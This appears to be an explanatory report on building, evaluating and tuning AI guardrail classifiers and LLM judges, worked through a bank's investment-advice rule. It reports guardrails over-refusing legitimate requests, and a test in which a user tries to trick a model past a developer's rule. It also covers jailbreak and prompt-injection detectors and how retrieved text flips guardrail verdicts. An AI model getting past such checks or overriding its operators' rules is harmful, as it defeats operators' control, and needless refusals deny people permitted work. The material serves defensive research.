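A team can encode a written policy in three ways. The oldest is to train a classifier on human-labelled examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* argues that a large labelled dataset reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If one annotator in ten misreads the rule, the other nine can outweigh the error, whereas a badly worded sentence in a prompt can affect every message it applies to. But combining many people's labels can also hide a real dispute. If Maya and Tom each labelled half of the bank's examples, the classifier would learn a blend of their two readings that neither would defend.

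A team can instead write the rules first and have a language model generate the examples. Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers this way, giving a model a written list of permitted and forbidden content and training the classifiers on the synthetic requests and answers it produced. When the policy changes, the team generates new data and retrains, which takes less human labour than relabelling. But a rule that is too broad will produce thousands of examples with the same fault. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that the constitutional classifier on Claude 4 Opus blocked a request they considered legitimate, for a study plan in synthetic biology. A single case can't show whether the rules, the generated data or the threshold was responsible.

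The newest approach is to give the filter the policy at run time, along with the text to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way, so the bank could change Rule 3 and test the new version the same afternoon. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subtle subjects, and for teams with too few examples to train a good classifier. It also states the limits on accuracy, speed and cost mentioned earlier.

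OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its labels were right under all of them. The larger model scored on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller on 43.6%. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, so the tuned models did well for their size, but a team shouldn't expect a model given several policies at once to apply all of them reliably.

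The report also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented content, such as wording that doesn't match the policy it was given. An engineer who reads "blocked under Rule 3" should treat it as a clue rather than a record of what happened.

Supplying the policy at run time removes the need to retrain, but it requires more reasoning from the guardrail, according to *LPG* (2026), a paper on making such guardrails faster. The guardrail has to read a possibly long document, find the clauses that apply and reach a verdict from them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models do this, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. The guardrail had to name every rule that each conversation broke, and no others.

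The policies had three levels of difficulty. The easiest had about 16 independent rules each. The middle level averaged 29 rules and added exceptions and conditions, like those in the bank's Rule 1. The hardest had similar structures but used invented terms, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about safety in training. The researchers also tested a version where the guardrail checked one rule at a time. The table shows how often two of the models named exactly the right set.

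| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 did best overall on a broader measure that allows small errors, so weak models don't explain these scores. The scoring is harsh, though, because the average conversation broke about six rules, and a guardrail that found five of them would fail the test but still block the message. Language models wrote both the conversations and the policies, so real policies may be easier or harder, although experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed.

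The most useful result for a product team is the jump from 2.0% to 42.3%. The smaller, specialised model could apply many of the rules one at a time, including those with exceptions, but failed when it had to work through the whole policy by itself. In the one-at-a-time version, the researchers had already gathered the relevant context for each rule. A team would have to do that itself and pay for more model calls, which seems affordable for a policy as short as the bank's.

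Exceptions caused most of the errors at the middle level. Zhang, He and colleagues report that a common failure was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled it, despite context that ruled it out. At the bank, "My brother phoned to say gold is going up. Should I buy some?" mentions a phone call and an investment, so a guardrail might wrongly send it to the fraud team. The bank's examples should include a near miss like this for every exception.

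Plain yes-or-no verdicts are easier. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge AI agents' behaviour under policies supplied at run time. Some of the training data consisted of paired examples in which a change of policy or behaviour changes the right verdict. Their mid-sized model was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, DynaBench. This gap is a reason to test any such guardrail on the team's own policy rather than rely on a published score.

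### Who controls which layer

So far the bank has written its own policy, but many products have several authors. In Slack, the companies that train the underlying models decide what those models refuse. Slack adds its own protections. Each customer's administrators then choose one of three settings for the content filters:

- Maximum is meant to block everything that Default blocks, plus the profiling of individual employees, such as by performance or protected characteristics.
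- Default is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity.
- None applies no additional content filters.

Even under None, Slack keeps its other guardrails, including the filter for phishing addresses and the checks on output format. Workspace owners and administrators can change the setting on ordinary plans, and organisation owners and administrators can change it on enterprise plans. Slack says it offers the choice because some customers have to meet internal or regional rules, and others find that the filters block legitimate work, such as searching for security information.

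This division is sensible because Slack can't know whether a given customer is a hospital or a security firm, while no customer has a good reason to want phishing links. But the control is coarse. A security team that keeps triggering the prompt-attack filter can turn it off only by choosing None, which also turns off the hate-speech filter. The boundary between settings isn't entirely clear either. Slack's general example of a blocked request is asking who your most unproductive coworker is, yet it lists employee profiling only under Maximum.

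Layers can also share one model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, so that the company hosting the model and the developer building on it can each set rules. The model doesn't always follow this ranking. In one test, a developer told the model never to output a certain phrase and a user tried to trick it into doing so. The larger version passed 78.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the general model it was built from. OpenAI ran these tests in ordinary chat, a use it doesn't recommend for this model, so the results may not predict how the model behaves as a filter. Even so, a company that can't let later layers override its rules should enforce them in a separate check that those layers can't send instructions to.

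Separate checks also have a drawback. If a message must pass all of them, each new check can only make the product stricter, and customers may face a combination of rules that no single organisation chose.

### What no guardrail can decide perfectly

For some policies, no amount of work on the policy and the filter can eliminate every error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, preprint, November 2026) works out which policies these are.

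In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, where an output is any finite string of characters. A guard is a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these requirements is trivial, since a guard can block everything or pass everything. For language models that could produce any finite string, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given string is forbidden.

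If such an algorithm exists, the team can use it as the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, anyone can run it on a string to find out whether the string is forbidden, so the guard is itself the algorithm. For an undecidable policy, every guard must be wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections and get a perfect guard, which is impossible.

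One undecidable policy is a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and deletes a customer's records only if the calculation finishes. To apply the ban, the guard has to determine whether the calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their results follow from classic theorems like this one, and their contribution is to set out what those theorems imply for guardrails.

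Despite this result, exact enforcement is possible in several cases. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable. Any policy on outputs with a maximum length is also decidable, because there are only finitely many such outputs, but this doesn't give engineers a practical way to build the guard. The most useful case is a monitor that sees every action before it happens and can stop it. Such a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. The bank can't always tell from a program's text whether it will delete records, but it can refuse every delete command when it arrives. This strengthens the case for the tool checks described earlier.

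The theorem is about all possible strings, but real customers send a tiny, repetitive selection of them, so it can't be used to predict how often a guardrail will be wrong in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as you like. The guard passes a long enough finite list of permitted outputs and blocks everything else. That list would be hard to compile, but because it exists, the theorem can't justify a claim that guardrails must fail, say, 1% of the time. The theorem also doesn't settle whether the bank's advice rule is decidable. That question makes sense only once the policy specifies a definite set of outputs, and the arguments between Maya and Tom come before that point.

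A guard with a low average error rate can still allow large losses, because attackers look for the messages it gets wrong. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the guard handles everyone else. As an invented example, if one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of those attacks succeed, and each success causes at least £10,000 of damage, the bank loses an average of at least 50p per conversation.

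Amer and colleagues conclude that if no guard can enforce a policy exactly, the policy should state which errors it tolerates, at what rate, under what use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. This is good practice even for policies that are decidable in principle. For Rule 3, the bank might accept that the filter misses one in 200 requests for a recommendation and wrongly blocks one in 100 permitted messages, both measured on a sample of recent conversations. It might also set separate limits for deliberate attacks and name a person to review the failures.

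## Building and testing the filter

Suppose the bank wants to train a small classifier for Rule 3, the ban on investment recommendations. The team has a written policy and a target for each kind of error, but it still needs several thousand messages labelled "block" or "allow".

### From the policy to a trained classifier

The best examples for building and testing the filter are the bank's own customer messages, because they resemble the messages it will have to judge. But a new product has no messages yet, and forbidden messages are rare. If 2% of messages break the policy, staff have to read about 50 to find one.

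The team could instead use text that other people have published and labelled, but the labels will reflect those people's policy and mistakes. It could also have a language model write the examples. Lompo (2026), a developer building a classifier for teenagers' conversations, combined more than 40 invented personas with lists of slang and of troubles such as pressure at school. One model wrote each conversation, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored it for nine signals. This method can produce any number of rare cases, but they may not match how a troubled fifteen-year-old actually writes. If the scoring model has the same inaccuracies as the writing model, it will not catch them.

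Whatever their source, the examples must include harmless lookalikes, which are permitted messages that use the same words as forbidden ones. If every "block" example mentions gold or shares and every "allow" example is about a lost card, the classifier can do well in training by reacting to the words "gold" and "shares". It will then block a customer who has lost her gold card. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar fault when it compared the filters on three cloud platforms. The filters often flagged harmless requests to review code, probably because code contains keywords and formats that also appear in attacks.

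Before training, the team sets aside two portions of the labeled examples, a validation set and a test set. Training software runs the rest through a pretrained language model many times and adjusts the classifier until its scores come close to the labels. The team uses the validation set to choose settings such as when to stop training. It should use the test set only at the end.

A random split can make this test too easy. If one template produced 500 of the examples, near copies will end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can pass by recognising the template. Holding back a whole source makes the test harder. For instance, the bank could train on generated messages and call-centre transcripts, then test on real chats.

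The last step is a trial on live traffic, in which the filter records its decisions without acting on them. AWS supports this with an option to report a detection and let the conversation continue. Staff should then label a random sample of all messages, because the flagged ones don't include those the filter missed.

### A self-harm detector in use

*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a detector built at IBM to flag text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The detector passed its held-out test but then did badly on real exchanges with language models.

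The researchers used 40,000 Reddit posts, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Posts from a forum called SuicideWatch were labelled as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless, so the labels were based on where someone had posted rather than a reader's judgement of the text.

They then tested the detector on 20,000 entries from internal logs of prompts and model responses. Five people had labelled these entries, and the researchers kept only those on which all five agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes the borderline cases, which are the hardest for a filter to classify. The table shows the results for the detector and a retrained version.

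| | Reddit test posts, first detector | Logs, first detector | Logs, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.15% | 99.35% | 99.88% |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 98.13% | 30.19% | 82.18% |
| Recall (share of self-harm text caught) | 96.03% | 35.96% | 93.26% |
| False positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |

The first detector was far less useful on the logs, even though its accuracy rose. Going by the percentages, only 89 of the 20,000 entries were about self-harm. The detector caught 32 of them, missed 57 and flagged 74 harmless entries. As with the bank's input check, flagging nothing would have been more accurate.

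The detector found 96% of self-harm cases in the Reddit test posts but only 36% in the logs. Seven in ten of its flags on the logs were wrong, and Zhang and Ren call such detectors almost unusable because of false refusals. But its false positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit. Precision fell because self-harm made up about half of the Reddit test posts and less than half a percent of the log entries. With the same error rates as on Reddit, the detector would have flagged about 350 harmless log entries and 85 genuine ones, for a precision of about 20%.

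This is an effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a filter was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. The researchers suspected two causes. One was that text written by a language model differs from text written by people. To test this, they had a model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, and recall fell to 69.85% while the false positive rate barely changed. A numerical measure of similarity suggested that the paraphrases kept the posts' meaning, but one of the two published examples drops a line about feeling alone, and the other adds a thought of "just disappearing". Some of the fall in recall may therefore come from changed meaning rather than from the style of machine text.

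The other suspected cause was that people discuss far more subjects with a language model than appear in two Reddit forums. So Zhang and Ren ran the first detector over log data, had people check what it flagged, and kept the false positives. After removing duplicates and checking for variety, they added these texts to the training data as a third class, "neutral", which counts as harmless when the detector is in use. The retrained detector missed 6 of the 89 self-harm entries, down from 57, and flagged 18 harmless ones, down from 74, but it lost about half a percentage point of accuracy on Reddit posts.

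This remedy is attractive because the faulty detector finds the harmless lookalikes itself, and people only have to confirm them. The researchers also trained a two-class version in which the false positives from the logs replaced the teenagers' posts. It caught 85 of the 89 entries and wrongly flagged 28, so the examples from real use seem to matter more than the third class.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The training texts and the benchmark came from the same logs, and Zhang and Ren don't report keeping them separate, so the detector may have been tested on some harmless entries it was trained on. They also don't explain why adding only harmless examples reduced misses so much. On a second benchmark of 6,000 records from another internal platform, the retrained detector found every case of self-harm, but more than 60% of its flags were still wrong.

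### When retrieved documents reach the check

Distribution shift can also come from the product's design. Many assistants fetch documents and add them to the customer's message before calling the main model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If engineers place the input check just before that call, the check receives the documents as well as the message.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how added passages affect five guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard, and two general-purpose gpt-oss models from OpenAI that were prompted to act as guardrails. Each guardrail received 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages were benign, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

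| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of verdicts that flipped | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64%, in a hand-labelled sample of 150 |

For the output checks, the researchers kept the answer the same and changed only whether the guardrail saw the documents along with the request. A guardrail's stability rank as an input check didn't predict its rank as an output check. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five guardrails when checking inputs, but the most stable of the Llama Guard models when checking outputs.

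The documents mostly pushed verdicts on requests towards "safe". In a separate test with 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of input verdicts flipped, but two-thirds of those flips corrected a false positive. This is probably because guardrails associate encyclopaedia prose with harmless text. At the bank, a customer might ask how to take money from his mother's account without her noticing. The guardrail could mistake that request for a routine enquiry if it appears next to the bank's page on powers of attorney.

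Retrieving fewer documents wouldn't help much, because a single document caused most of the effect. Randomly chosen documents also flipped verdicts. Giving the larger gpt-oss model more room to reason reduced flips by only about 0.5 percentage points for input checks and 1.5 for output checks. The smaller model used up its output limit and returned no verdict about 20% of the time. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved text often reduced the number of flips, but for four of the five input checks it increased the share of flips that went from right to wrong.

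The study used one corpus and five guardrails, so the bank should expect different percentages. It can avoid much of the problem by running the input check on the customer's message alone, before retrieval. It should then inspect the documents separately for injected instructions. The grounding check needs the documents, but it can run separately from the check for forbidden content.

### New prompts and other languages

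A filter can also do badly on prompts that differ from published ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points. The model with the highest overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

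Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data. That is plausible, but the new prompts were also harder, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. The variation between models is more informative because it shows that a model with a high public score can drop a lot on new prompts or only a little.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One widely used detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from a collection published after the detector's release. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of zero means the detector caught nothing. But the detector was built to find prompt injections and the second collection lists harmful requests, so the change of task may explain part of the drop. Young counts the same collection among the public benchmarks. Whether a test is unseen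 depends on the data a particular model was trained on, which buyers usually can't check.

Language is another source of shift. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, finds that guardrail models score highest in English. One general model reached an F1 of 98.56 out of 100 in English, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard reached 97.26. The paper calls these scores a deceptive ceiling because they don't carry over to languages with little training data. The bank therefore can't estimate its miss rate in Welsh or Urdu from a test in English.

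However, English isn't always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined the refusals of main models rather than separate filters, using 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. If a product combines a filter with a model's own refusals, the two may therefore be weakest in different languages.

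Training a separate filter for every language would be expensive. *CREST* (2025) instead sorts 100 languages into groups, translates the training data into 13 well-resourced languages drawn from those groups, and trains one multilingual classifier on the translations. Related languages are supposed to benefit without training examples of their own. This looks like a reasonable way to get broad coverage, but the test messages shouldn't all be machine-translated too. In the study of refusals, native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most unusual results. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argues for evaluating guardrails in each language and context where people will use them. The bank would need native speakers to write some of its test messages, with the slang and mixed languages that customers use.

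### Classifiers compared with LLM judges

The bank could skip training and put Rule 3 into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, describes the choice as balancing the flexibility of LLM judges against reliability and portability. The publisher, the software company Red Hat, sells one of the options compared, so the bank should repeat the comparison on its own messages.

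The retrieval study allows a fairly direct comparison of accuracy, because its gpt-oss judges received the same prompt template as the fine-tuned Llama Guards. The judges missed fewer harmful requests than the Llama Guards did, but they had the highest false positive rates on harmless lookalikes. They may have just been stricter, so the result doesn't show that they were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A fairer test would adjust every guardrail to the same false positive rate and then compare their misses, but that requires each guardrail to give a score with every verdict.

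Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares specialist classifiers with prompted gpt-oss models on the same 7,232 prompts. It finds that some models catch more unsafe prompts but also block more safe ones, and concludes that no single guardrail is best for every product. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, did the work in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested. The company treats its gpt-oss results as exploratory because it wrote the judging prompt itself, and another prompt might do better or worse.

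*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* reports that a small general model from Google works well enough as a judge for live public-service chatbots in Singapore. The test used real harmless queries and machine-generated attacks. Combining several judges brought only modest gains, so a team should probably improve its prompt and examples before paying for more judges.

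A judge is easier to adapt to a new policy, but a classifier is easier to move between suppliers if the team holds the model file and can run it anywhere. The team can also move a judge's prompt to another supplier's model, but has to retest it because the same prompt may produce different verdicts. When the bank changes its main model, either kind of output check will receive answers in an unfamiliar style.

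For Rule 3, the bank could start with a judge, have staff correct its verdicts on real messages, and train a classifier once it has enough corrected examples. OpenAI similarly recommends a policy-reading model when labelled examples are scarce. A busy service may have to choose between the judge and the classifier based on speed and cost.

### Public scores and the team's own test set

*Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) describes a sensible workflow in which a developer tries a guardrail by hand and then runs it against large public datasets of risky prompts. These datasets can expose a broken configuration, but they are much less useful for predicting how well a filter will work in a particular product, even when none of their items has leaked into the filter's training data.

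One reason is that models use different definitions of "unsafe". In the comparison by Artificial Analysis, the category list for one NVIDIA model includes profanity, sexual content and unauthorised advice. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard mentions neither profanity nor advice, and gives a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content. The comparison scores both models against the same labels, so a model can lose points for applying its own policy correctly. The bank also can't learn from either score how the model would handle a question about gold.

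The labels can be doubtful. Zhang and Ren found a self-harm label in ToxicChat, one of the three datasets in that comparison, on a question about encouraging a wife who wants to weigh more than 600 pounds. They consider the label a mistake, though another team's policy might well forbid such a question.

Public sets also tend to contain few harmless prompts that look unsafe. Of the 7,232 prompts in the comparison, 250 come from a collection of safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. Most of the rest come from ToxicChat, in which about 93% of prompts are harmless, but ordinary harmless chat is easy to classify correctly. According to *ExpGuard*, current guardrail models mostly address general conversation and leave gaps in finance, medicine and law, where requests are full of technical terms. The paper offers a specialised model and dataset, which would be a better starting point for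 a bank but would still reflect someone else's policy.

Two scores may not be comparable even if they come from datasets with the same name. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the documentation for a Mozilla.ai guardrail library, describes software that blocks comparisons unless the dataset revision and other test conditions match.

A team can sometimes fit a ready-made classifier to its own policy without retraining it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small layer that estimates whether each of the classifier's verdicts is correct under the deployer's policy. The layer improved results for three classifiers on two benchmarks, and in the best case caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. The bank would still need its own labelled messages to test whether the layer works for Rule 3.

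The bank's test set should contain:

- a random sample of real messages, so that the team can see how many flags would be wrong in normal use
- extra forbidden messages, including indirect ones such as "What do people my age invest in?"
- harmless lookalikes for every rule and near misses for every exception
- messages in each language that customers use, with typos and slang
- the exact text that the check will receive, including earlier turns or documents if the product passes them on
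- answers from the bank's current main model, if the filter also checks outputs
- recent jailbreak attempts, reported separately so that they don't distort the figures for ordinary customers

At least two people should label each message under the written policy. The team should keep the messages they disagree on as a separate group in the test, because dropping them would make the test easier than filtering real messages.

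The set also has to be large enough to test the filter against the bank's targets. If a filter misses none of *n* independently chosen forbidden messages, its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that the filter misses no more than one in 200, the bank therefore needs about 600 forbidden messages with no misses. With 2% of traffic forbidden, a random sample would need about 30,000 messages to include that many. The team will therefore have to search for forbidden messages or write them, and accept that its estimate of the miss rate is less certain than its estimate of false positives.

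Traffic keeps changing after the test. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares the classifier's recent scores with earlier ones and needs no labels. It detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, after about 40 messages on average. But false alarms rose 5.4-fold on the mixed traffic of a real product unless the monitor was first calibrated on similar traffic. A change in scores doesn't prove that the classifier has become less accurate, so the team should label a fresh sample after an alarm to check.

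A monitor that tracks only the classifier's average confidence would miss some failures. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examined classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers another model uses to represent text. When the researchers altered those numbers by 1% to 2% to imitate an update to that model, the classifiers did little better than guessing, but their average confidence stayed at 70% to 75%. A team that builds its filter this way should retrain it and repeat the labelled test whenever the embedding model changes.

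## Choosing how strict the filter should be

The bank's classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the team has to choose the threshold for flagging one. Suppose the team tries four thresholds on 1,000 messages, 20 of which are forbidden. The numbers are invented, and the row for 0.5 matches the earlier table of outcomes.

| Threshold | Misses, out of 20 | False positives, out of 980 |
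|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 1 |

Raising the threshold lets through more forbidden messages as well as more permitted ones. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some permitted messages score higher than some forbidden ones. The classifier might give 0.55 to "What do people my age invest in?", which Rule 3 forbids, and 0.60 to "What is a bond fund?", which it permits. Any threshold that blocks the first message also blocks the second, so only a better classifier can get both right.

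Some developers start from how much traffic they can tolerate flagging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic set thresholds so that a filter flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. A flag rate is easy to measure because nobody has to label anything, and the share of traffic wrongly flagged can't be higher than the share flagged. But it doesn't measure how many forbidden requests get through, which Anthropic had to estimate separately by having people attack the system.

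A threshold is also less useful when a guardrail writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to recognise unsafe text. With reasoning and the default threshold, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe text and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe text. When they raised the threshold until the model flagged only 1% of safe text, it caught 13.8% of unsafe text. Without reasoning, the model caught 40.0% at the same 1% limit, although its overall accuracy was lower.

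The researchers found that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict is wrong. In one case, the score for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% "unsafe" as the model reasoned. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same problem in another guardrail, where 99.8% of scores were at one extreme or the other. These extreme scores are another reason to compare guardrails at the same low false positive rate. In the Apple study, combining the scores from both modes made up for much of what each mode lacked.

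### Why most flags can be wrong

As with IBM's self-harm detector, the effect of a false positive rate, even one as low as 1%, depends on the base rate, which is the share of traffic that breaks the policy. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages a day and 0.1% of them are forbidden. Its filter catches 95% of the forbidden messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Of the 1,000 forbidden messages, it catches 950 and misses 50.
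- Of the 999,000 permitted messages, it wrongly flags 9,990.

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (about 8.7%) are correct. If staff took two minutes to review each flag, they would spend about 333 hours a day on the false ones.

The filter is still 99% accurate, since it classifies 989,960 of the million messages correctly. If the team cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%, the filter makes 999 false flags and about 49% of its flags are correct. Catching every forbidden message while leaving the false positive rate at 1% would raise the share of correct flags to only 9.1%. Even with a 0.1% false positive rate, the filter is slightly less accurate than one that never flags anything.

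Precision, the share of flags that are right, follows from a formula that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out:

precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, c is the share of forbidden messages the filter catches, and f is the false positive rate. The table applies the formula to a filter that catches 95% of forbidden messages.

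| Base rate | Precision with 1% false positives | Precision with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 0.05% | 4.5% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

The last two base rates are realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares detecting these messages to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

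It also warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. If the true share is 0.01%, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 1% of messages, a hundred times the true share. The team therefore has to label a sample of messages to estimate how often customers break the policy, rather than rely on its flag count.

Another common measure, the ROC curve, plots the share of forbidden messages caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that summaries of this curve, unlike precision, don't depend on the base rate. These summaries are therefore convenient for comparing two filters, but a buyer can't use them to predict how many flags will be wrong.

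Low precision matters less when a flag doesn't block anyone. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation after it replies, and uses the result for monitoring and later review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this check finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Refusing 1% of harmless conversations would annoy a lot of people, but reviewing them may be manageable. The 78% is measured against another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss.

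Better precision also saves reviewers' time. *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (Kumari) reports that in OpenAI's early internal tests, the company's new detector for child sexual abuse images cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse.

### Setting a limit on misses

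Choosing the threshold with the fewest total errors can let through many forbidden messages. In the first table, the four thresholds produce 86, 32, 14 and 12 errors, so a team using this rule would pick 0.9 and let through 11 of the 20 forbidden messages. This happens because permitted messages are far more common and the total counts every error equally, so making a customer rephrase a question counts as much as giving a customer investment advice the bank isn't allowed to offer.

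Jawad and colleagues instead keep two rates separate. R is the share of forbidden messages that the filter lets through, and U is the share of permitted messages that it lets through.

The team sets the highest miss rate it will accept, called α, and chooses the filter with the highest U among those with R ≤ α. If the bank sets α at 10%, the thresholds 0.3 and 0.5 both qualify. The bank should choose 0.5 because it passes 96.9% of permitted messages, compared with 91.3% at 0.3. Neither R nor U depends on the base rate, so this choice still holds if forbidden messages become twice as common but otherwise stay the same.

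Another option is to weight each kind of error by the harm it does and set the filter to minimise the expected harm. This can work for card fraud, where both errors cost money. But few teams could say how many false refusals are as bad as one answer that encourages self-harm, and a limit on misses is easier for lawyers and engineers to agree on.

A filter that blocks everything would meet this limit, so the bank should also set a minimum pass rate. If no filter meets both limits, the team has to improve the filter or reduce what the product does. A developer can also deliberately accept a lower pass rate, as Anthropic does with its safety margin for cybersecurity requests. If a message has to pass several checks, the minimum pass rate should apply to all of them together, because their false positives add up.

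### How many test cases the limit requires

The bank's 10% miss rate comes from 2 misses in 20 cases. A filter that really misses 28% of forbidden messages would miss 2 or fewer in about one such test in 20, so the test is too small to show that the filter meets the limit.

The earlier 3/*n* rule for a test with no misses approximates an exact calculation. If the filter's true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 cases. The team therefore needs 59 cases without a miss to conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%.

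Testing several prompts and choosing the best one makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose ten prompts for an LLM judge each have a true miss rate of 5%, and the team runs all of them on 59 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one prompt misses nothing is almost 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion among the prompts, so each of the ten gets 0.5% instead of 5%.

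| | To show a miss rate of at most 5% | To show a miss rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no misses | 59 cases | 299 cases |
| One prompt, one miss | 93 cases | 473 cases |
| Best of ten prompts, no misses | 104 cases | 528 cases |

Teams can test all ten prompts on the same cases, and the stricter standard increases the number of cases needed only slowly, so testing ten prompts doesn't require ten times as many cases as testing one.

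These numbers are minimums, and a good filter can still fail the test. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases a filter needs for a good chance of passing. The paper studies systems that act only when confident, and limits the share of those actions that are wrong, but the same statistics apply to filters.

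In the paper's example, the error limit is 10% and the system should have an 80% chance of passing the test. If the true error rate is 5%, the test needs 179 cases, or 450 per group if the team wants a separate guarantee for each of 50 groups. If the true error rate is 9%, it needs 13,407 cases for each of those groups. It therefore usually takes less work to build a filter with an error rate well below the limit than to prove that a borderline one meets it.

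The same calculations apply to false positives. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, points out that 150 normal images are too few to guarantee a false positive rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The bank has plenty of permitted messages to test on, so it is more likely to run short of forbidden ones.

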